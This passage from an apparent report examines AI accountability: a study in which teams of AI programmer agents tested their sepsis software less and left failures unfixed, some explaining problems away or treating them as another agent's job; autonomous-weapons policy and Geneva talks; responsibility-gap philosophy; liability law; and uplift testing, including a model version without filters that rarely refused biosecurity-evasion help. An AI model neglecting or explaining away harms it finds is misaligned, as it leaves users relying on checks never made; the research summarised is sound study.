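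Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest.

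Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists have observed when each bystander leaves an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered less often that it was failing to identify sick patients. When they did discover the problem, they tried to fix it less often. Some treated it as another agent's job or explained it away.

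The table shows each arrangement's gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
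| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a programmer agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work. It hardly affected testing or repairs, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Only the safety lead and the document together worked reliably. The improvement with the group chat could be due to chance, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

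The adjustment cannot prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because teams were not randomly assigned to test or repair their programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models in the study, classified the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. In a second task, a news recommender, teams let through more misinformation than single agents, but diffusion of responsibility explained this less clearly. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others, so a team's behaviour on one task does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. All the models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently.

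The programmer agents stuck to their assigned parts, as users generally want. An agent that rewrote the others' work on its own initiative could do a lot of damage. But a person who receives only the finished program is an observer of the team, and may be relying on checks that no agent has made.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense issued the main American policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. A commander may exercise this judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each target.

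The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. The exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attacks too fast for people to handle. The department also requires a weapon to have performed well under realistic conditions. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies these reviews to particular weapons, so outsiders can't easily tell how much human judgment it has considered appropriate.

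Other governments' wording is similarly flexible. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's policy of "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context, and NATO's call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum decision time or amount of information, so an army could claim to follow any of them while giving an officer 20 seconds per target.

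On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) combines faster adoption of AI with a promise that systems will be "steerable, controllable". In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack.

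Some senators want to put the requirement for human judgment into law, where the Pentagon could not change it alone. Senator Mark Kelly (2026) proposed a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft of the annual defense bill, which would let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Responsibility does not guarantee control, though, because a law can hold an officer responsible for a weapon that the officer had no time to stop.

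### What countries agreed in Geneva

International rules are further off. In November 2026 scores of countries met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The UN secretary-general wanted negotiations to start in 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year.

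After a week of talks, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that nearly everyone else supports.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Israel had also signaled that it was reluctant to accept binding rules. ABC News attributes the Russian and American positions to a desire for more freedom to develop such weapons, and campaigners accused both countries of blocking stronger language. A country that fears falling behind has reason to resist limits that its rivals might ignore, but it also has reason to want limits that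 bind everyone.

The Red Cross objects to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, which its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said crosses a moral line. This objection would hold even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The existing laws of war still apply, and Hinds said that commanders remain responsible for using force lawfully.

### Locks and access limits

Limits on access to AI models work somewhat like the locks on nuclear weapons, because both depend on permission rather than skill. A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose its customers, refuse certain requests and close accounts. But a nuclear lock has to block only one act, which is almost never legitimate, while an AI company has to pick out harmful requests from a huge number of harmless ones. A dangerous task may also look innocent when a user divides it into parts. The company loses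 this control over any copy of the model that runs on someone else's computer.

The American government controls the codes for its nuclear weapons, and the companies that helped build them cannot veto their use. AI companies have had more say. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, the June memorandum requires agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Such contracts protect a commander from losing a system during an operation, but they also remove a check by people who may know the model's weaknesses better than the commander does.

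A code or password controls who can start a system. After launch, a nuclear missile follows a course that planners have already set. An AI agent may work for days and change its plan many times, so its user also needs limits on what it may do after it starts and a way to find out what it has done.

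## Who answers for the harm?

When an AI agent does damage after working alone for days, a complete log records what it did but not who is responsible. The user may not have known what the agent was doing, and the company that trained it may never have heard of the user. Responsibility is usually clearer with a rifle, because the person who chose the target also pulled the trigger.

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which we cannot fairly blame anyone. With an ordinary machine, he wrote, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. The manual may be unwritten, as with a candle. Everyone knows how candles behave, so people who burn down their house with one are responsible. The manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, since candles are not supposed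 to do that.

No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning after its sale. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such systems learn by trial and error, so they will make some errors even if their makers did everything right.

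The general argument goes as follows:

1. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The operator did not control what the machine did.
3. The builder could not foresee it.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing we can blame.
5. So there is nobody we can fairly blame.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) applies this argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. We could punish the aircraft only if it could suffer in a way that mattered morally. But such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at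 risk.

That leaves the commanding officer, who did not make the decision. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because we owe that much respect to our enemies and their families. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because either nobody answers for the dead or an officer takes the blame for something the officer could not control.

### Did somebody accept the risk?

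People can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing any particular one, so the premise about foresight is weaker than it looks. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that people who send out an autonomous weapon know it may behave unexpectedly and, in the worst case, attack the wrong people. They choose, reasonably or recklessly, to impose that risk on everyone in the area.

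Sparrow had considered this reply. He agreed that an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, but thought the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He compared such weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but too immature to be blamed.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Likewise, it is negligent to let learner drivers go out alone, even if they can nearly drive. Their argument is stronger, because entrusting a dangerous task to something not quite competent is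 itself a decision that a person can answer for.

But Kony wanted unjust killings. It is harder to say who is responsible when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon and it still kills the wrong person. For such cases, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable a system has to be, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk if it fails. Suppose a bridge collapses. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years rainstorm caused the collapse, there may be nobody to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money.

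One death may not be enough to tell these cases apart. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is too dangerous. Likewise, a single wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon may not show that the weapon is too dangerous. Simpson and Müller's reply narrows the gap a good deal, but they accept that some deaths would remain for which nobody deserves blame. They think this is permissible if the weapon distributes risk fairly. They also think governments have a duty to regulate the weapon's design and manufacture.

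### Sharing the blame

People in armies routinely share responsibility, but those who argue for a responsibility gap look for one person who had enough control and foresight. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape of a 14-year-old girl and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived its rules to enlist him despite his criminal record. On a form that asked about his interests, he wrote "None other than killing Iraqis". Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis.

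Green and the officers who left him on duty are all guilty, and neither his guilt nor theirs lessens the other. Schieman argues that officers who use autonomous weapons have a similar duty to know whether those weapons can tell soldiers from civilians. A machine cannot be blamed as a soldier can, so more depends on the commander's competence and foresight. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks for responsibility in the chain of command.

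Green's officers had plenty of warning, though, and the argument for a responsibility gap is about acts that come without warning. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, an arrangement they call a "blank check". This would guarantee that someone answers for the harm, but it would not make that person guilty. A government could also easily find a volunteer with no power to keep a bad weapon out of service.

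### Human soldiers leave gaps too

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Heller (2023) argues that the accountability gap is real but not new. A war crime requires intent, knowledge or, in some cases, recklessness. A bombardier commits no war crime if wind blows a bomb aimed at a military base into a neighbouring village. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank and destroys it also commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Gaps in accountability are therefore a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if those weapons cause more unaccountable deaths than soldiers do.

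Critics of autonomous weapons also worry about the "many hands" involved, since programmers, officers and manufacturers can all blame one another. Heller replies that many hands can help, because only one person has to be guilty for someone to answer for the harm. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known about the fault, but if the programmer knew, Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

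This example is less reassuring than Heller suggests. The programmer may have known about the fault but not that the weapon would encounter police, while the officer knew about the police but not the fault. Together they knew enough to prevent the deaths, but neither had the knowledge needed for a conviction. Human organisations also have this problem, which supports Heller's claim that it is not new, but dividing the work among more people, many of them in private companies, could make it more common.

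Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that setting a weapon's targeting rules in advance is not the same as judging a person in front of you. They also accuse him of comparing flawed humans with an idealised machine. He cited a weapon detector as nearly 95% accurate, a figure they traced to a company's promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. They think real systems will reduce human judgment to approving a rapid series of suggestions.

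Their criticism weakens Heller's forecast that machines will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. His point about criminal law still holds, because it does not depend on how good the machines become. But the number of unaccountable deaths depends on both how often armies attack and how often those attacks go wrong. If autonomous weapons make mistakes at the same rate as soldiers but carry out ten times as many attacks, they will cause ten times as many such deaths. Criminal guilt is also only one part of accountability. Matthias writes that being responsible can mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked. The soldier who hit the ambulance can do that, and the army can retrain or dismiss him.

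### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people usually find someone to blame for a disaster. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

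Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

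The operators made the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that morning. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, but it counted the failures of managers and regulators among them. According to Elish, news coverage and later popular accounts still focused on the operators.

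The same thing can happen on the road. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that the driver was looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had asked one person to watch a machine for hours in case it made a mistake, and Bainbridge and Hawley had long warned that people do this badly.

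The Patriot officer whom an army board wanted to reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown also fits the pattern. These cases cannot show how common the pattern is, because Elish chose hers to illustrate the idea, and people also blame companies for accidents. But they do show a danger in the replies to Sparrow, which is that a rule that someone must always answer for the harm can lead to punishing whoever was closest. The "blank check" would create a moral crumple zone that the person blamed had agreed to.

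### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to put a number on how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. They use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If each possible outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

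A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. The person's share of causal responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the action the person and machine take together, such as firing or holding fire. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them (the probability it gives to each possible situation), and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the final action for someone who knows nothing about the machine's part. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. In the model, only the person can cause this remaining uncertainty. The share is 0 if the machine's part fully determines the action, and 1 if the action does not depend on the machine.

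For a weapon whose computer labels each object as a target or not, a single label *Y* replaces all the machine's variables, and the formula becomes *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*). As an invented example, suppose the computer labels half of all objects as targets and the operator follows either label 90% of the time. The operator then fires at half of the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. *H*(*Z* | *Y*), the uncertainty that remains once we know the label, is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%.

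| How often the operator follows the label | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Douer and Meyer calculated how much a perfectly rational operator would rely on such a weapon's computer. They compared operator and computer by *detection sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average for other objects. The operator's share falls below 20% if the computer's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero if it is more than triple. Leaving time pressure aside, the result is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only veto it. An army can therefore give someone the final say over every shot even though that person hardly affects what happens.

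An operator whose priorities differ from the designers' keeps a larger share of the responsibility. Someone who cares much more than the designers did about sparing civilians has reason to distrust even a very accurate computer. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, a large difference in priorities raised the operator's share from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%.

The model assumes that operators know how good the machine is and that neither operator nor machine changes over time. It gives an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular death. It also leaves out most of what matters for blame. An operator who always agrees with the computer has a causal share of 0%, whether after studying every case for an hour or without looking at all. In the example above, an operator who ignores the computer and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. If Israeli officers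 really did take 20 seconds to approve nearly every man Lavender marked, their share was close to zero, yet failing to check may be what they are to blame for.

The formula also doesn't divide the machine's share among the people who built it, bought it and sent it into battle. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from a person's duties and from moral and legal responsibility. A low share for the operator is most useful as a warning that the operator may have been unable to prevent the harm, and that investigators should also look at other people's decisions.

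### Why gun makers rarely pay

American law places most of the responsibility for gun crime on the person who commits it. Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005 after a series of lawsuits tried to make gun companies pay for harm other people had caused, according to Wiley Rein's *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit*. The act bars most such suits. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) describes an exception for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns and so cause the harm. People can also sue over a defective gun, but if someone committed a crime by firing it, the act treats the crime as the only legal cause of the injury.

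Mexico tried to use the exception when it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor, arguing that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) explains that a company aids a crime only if it knowingly takes part in the wrongdoing, and that knowing some buyers will misuse its goods is not enough. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that gun makers can still lose if a plaintiff shows that they knowingly took part.

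Gun makers could foresee that criminals would use some of their guns. They would bear some moral responsibility under Leveringhaus's argument about known risks, but Congress and the court decided that foresight alone is not enough for legal liability. The companies have a stronger defense because a gun used in a robbery works as its makers intended and the robber chose the victim. An AI agent that harms someone while its user is doing something lawful is more like Matthias's exploding candle.

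### New rules for AI products

Matthias has come to see the gap partly as a matter of power. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive moves part of the burden to such companies. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national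 law, and it covers only products that companies place on the market after that date.

The directive greatly weakens the argument for a gap, because a victim can get compensation without finding anyone to blame. But it partly keeps the premise about foresight, because manufacturers can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so the bank clients whom the invented trading agent cheated would have to rely on other laws. It also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, so someone harmed by a freely shared model may have no manufacturer to sue.

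California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff alleges. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that others share the fault, or that they could not have foreseen the harm. A company can therefore still use Matthias's argument that nobody could have predicted what its software did.

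### Commanders and states

Consumer law does little for someone killed abroad by an army's weapon. Under international law, a state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the laws of war, even when soldiers disobey orders. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The United States compensated the victims and their families even though nobody had ordered the attack. A state could also compensate the victims of an autonomous weapon's mistake without first deciding which programmer or officer was at fault. But victims usually have no easy way to force a state to pay, and compensation does not punish anyone.

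*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors, such as a weapons company's managers, must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Prosecutors do not always need to name the person who committed the crime. In the Naser Orić case, an international court held that it can be enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control.

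A commander can be held responsible for failing to prevent a crime only if a subordinate commits one. According to Heller, nearly all scholars agree that a machine cannot be a subordinate in this sense. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians and none of the people involved acted with criminal intent, knowledge or recklessness, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented. This protection weakens with each mistake, because a commander who keeps using a weapon after it has killed the wrong people can hardly claim ignorance.

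In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests a way to establish in advance what commanders know. Commanders would authorise an autonomous system's actions beforehand, much as people write instructions for their medical care in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. They would first work with the system in trials and in simulations slow enough for them to follow each decision. If the weapon later did something they had seen in a trial, they could not call it unforeseeable. The method would be less useful for behaviour that never came up in testing.

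### Does accountability follow the skill?

Gun makers took over much of the skill that archers once needed, but responsibility has mostly stayed with the shooter, who still chooses the victim. In Europe, the duty to pay for harm caused by AI products is moving to their builders. This is mainly because builders can test the product, insure against its failures and spread the cost over all their customers, and less because they have the skill.

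States can pay compensation for an autonomous weapon's mistake, and commanders can answer for a reckless decision to use the weapon. But there may be nobody who bears the guilt that a soldier would bear for deliberately doing what the weapon did. If Sparrow's aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers and nobody had reason to expect it, the bombing would be a war crime by human standards, but no person would be guilty of it.

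The argument that nobody is responsible for the harm requires that nobody could have foreseen it. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, testers already knew about the fault. If the builders of an autonomous weapon must tell its commanders about every fault they find, fewer builders and commanders can later say that they could not have foreseen the harm.

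## How should an autonomous system be assessed?

Builders can only warn users about faults that somebody has found. The earlier questions about skill, control and accountability suggest a way to look for them:

1. List the steps from intention to effect.
2. For each step, record who supplies the skill, who can stop the system and who answers for the result.
3. Compare how often a novice succeeds without the system, a novice with it, an expert with it, and the system alone.
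4. Ask who could copy the system or modify it.
5. Repeat the assessment whenever the system takes over another step.

### An example with a software agent

Suppose a dental practice with 30 computers and no technical staff buys an AI agent to install security updates. The manager wants an urgent update on every computer within two days, without losing patient records or cancelling appointments.

| Step | Who supplies the skill | Who can stop it | Who answers for it |
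|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what must keep running | Manager | Manager | The practice |
| Find the computers that need the update | Developer | Manager, by switching the agent off | Developer |
| Test the update on one computer | Developer | Manager, by switching the agent off | Developer |
| Install it on the others | Developer | Manager, who must approve | Unclear: the manager approved, but the developer's agent did the work |
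| Notice a failure and restore the old version | Developer, or an outside technician if the agent fails | Technician, if someone calls in time | Nobody, because the contract doesn't mention it |

The doubtful entries are the most useful. The manager can refuse to approve the installation but can't tell from the agent's test report whether to refuse, so this approval is a weak control. The practice would also want to decide who is responsible for a failed restoration before it loses any records.

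Suppose trials then give these success rates, which are also invented:

| Who does the job | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Manager without the agent | 20% |
| Manager with the agent | 88% |
| Technician with the agent | 97% |
| Agent alone | 90% |

The agent raises the manager's chance of success by 68 percentage points. The technician's chance is still nine points higher than the manager's, probably because the technician can fix updates that go wrong. The manager seems to add nothing to the agent's own performance. Similarly, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse with AI than the AI did alone.

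But if the practice could already call a technician who succeeds 92% of the time without the agent, the agent gives the practice no uplift, though it may be cheaper. This is a reason to test experts without the system too.

If the agent runs on an open-weight model, someone could copy it, remove the approval step and use it to attack other people's computers. Copying is harder if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, but someone who stole the manager's password could still give the agent orders.

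Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the right thing to assess is often the complete system, including its memory, tools, credentials and surroundings as well as the model. An agent that can only read a database cannot directly delete patient records, whichever model it uses. Assessors therefore have to examine what the agent has access to, including credentials such as a manager's password.

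Testing a system with some of its safeguards removed can also reveal weaknesses that testing only the fully protected system would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one model with different protections. The versions with full protections always refused to help with evading biosecurity screening, but an early version without the separate filters for biological requests rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time.

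### Why a trial of the whole task can miss a real change

Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 1% of the time without a system and 5% of the time with it. A fivefold increase would be alarming, but a trial could easily miss it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided 5% test, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

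where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. In this case

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 281

So the trial needs about 280 people per group, or 560 in all, of whom only about 17 would succeed. The formula underestimates the sample needed when successes are this rare, and a standard correction raises the estimate to about 330 per group. With 45 people per group, an exact test would have less than a 2% chance of detecting the change.

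Testing single steps takes far fewer people. Suppose the whole improvement comes from one step, where the system raises a novice's chance from 15% to 75%, and the other steps together succeed one time in fifteen. The chance of completing the task still rises from 1% to 5%. But for a test of that step alone,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 7

or about 10 with the correction. Such tests also identify the step that improved, and they can give an early warning, since in the toy model the first three delegated steps hardly change the overall result. For a dangerous task, assessors can test some of the steps without letting anyone complete the whole.

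More tests mean more false alarms, though. If assessors test ten steps at the 5% level and the system makes no difference to any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to improve. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, this raises the sample size given by the uncorrected formula from 7 people per group to 12.

Step tests can also miss what happens between steps. Someone tested on the fourth step starts with a good result from the third, but in practice would start with their own flawed one. The tests also don't measure whether people know what to do next, and they omit any step the assessors forgot to list. Assessors can multiply the success rates of the steps to predict the overall rate, then check the prediction with a few complete attempts where that is safe. If the prediction is 30% and only 2 people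 in 40 succeed, the assessors have missed something important.

### Whom should assessors test?

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used step-by-step grading in a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and others with ordinary internet search. Nobody carried out the plans. Experts graded each step without knowing who had used AI, and assumed the earlier steps had succeeded.

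Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale. The model also had to help both people starting a plan and people revising one they had written without it. By this standard, only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model passed a retest.

The graders judged the model's instruction at least as good as an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, so good instruction did not reliably produce material uplift. But the rule could miss some real uplift, because it would not count a model that helps people start from nothing but adds little to a finished plan. An attacker could use such a model from the start.

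Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological groups had to have completed at least one relevant college course, but not a degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because they judged that such people could not turn a model's instructions into action, and would face so many other obstacles that success was implausible even with a very capable model. The nuclear group had no minimum, because introductory courses teach little about weapon design and the main danger is theft and smuggling of material, which is not an academic subject.

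Both reasons assume that the model gives advice and a person does the work. They become weaker if an agent can order supplies, run equipment and interpret the results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. Assessors should start including untrained people once a system can do the steps that used to stop them. Cybersecurity may already have reached that point, since the models that broke into AISI's hardest range needed only a goal.

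Untrained people also matter because there are so many of them. If a system adds five percentage points to the success rate of 1,000 trained people who attempt something harmful, 50 more will succeed. If a million untrained people tried, an increase of one hundredth of a percentage point would mean 100 more successes, and no feasible trial of the whole task could detect an increase that small.

Gupta and colleagues excluded experts partly because including people who could already plan an attack would supposedly inflate the measured effect of AI. But a trial compares people who have AI with similar people who don't, so existing skill should largely cancel out. Their better reason is that companies mostly want to know whether a model creates new attackers. Still, a trial without experts doesn't measure how much more damage existing attackers could do with AI. In the toy model, a tool that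 does four steps with 99% reliability adds 29 percentage points to the novice's chance of success and 27 to the expert's.

### Where AI companies set their thresholds

Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that say which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Gupta and colleagues compared several of these frameworks, using versions from 2023 to 2026, so some of the wording may be out of date.

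| Company | Whom the model would help | What that person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| OpenAI | A novice | Get from the idea to the release of a weapon |
| Anthropic | Someone with an undergraduate's technical background | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with limited resources | Develop, prepare and carry out an attack |

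Only Amazon's framework explicitly requires reliability for these weapons. Under the others, it is less clear whether a model that lets one novice in a hundred succeed meets the threshold.

The companies also need a baseline for comparison. Meta's includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI, which makes sense for measuring what one more model would add. But if each new model scored six points better than the last on a 100-point scale, none would reach Gupta and colleagues' 10% mark, even though five in a row would add 30 points. A fixed baseline would show the cumulative change but exaggerate what a company could prevent by withholding a single model, so assessors should report both comparisons.

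One model can fall into different categories for different dangers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top level, but "High" for biological and chemical dangers and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's novice threshold for weapons is about help to a person, so it corresponds to testing a novice with the system. Its top cybersecurity level is about what the model can do when given a high-level goal, which corresponds to testing the system alone.

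An agent can fail a test of working alone because it needs only a little help. Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation* to measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first works alone. If its success rate is below the target, a person starts approving or refusing its actions, then gives advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches the target. Assessors could then distinguish an agent that needs an expert working alongside it from one that needs only a couple of approvals.

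### Certifying the weapon instead of controlling each attack

A person's approval of each attack is a weak safeguard if they have no time to think. The roboticist Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people should certify autonomous weapons before use instead of relying on "meaningful human control" of each one.

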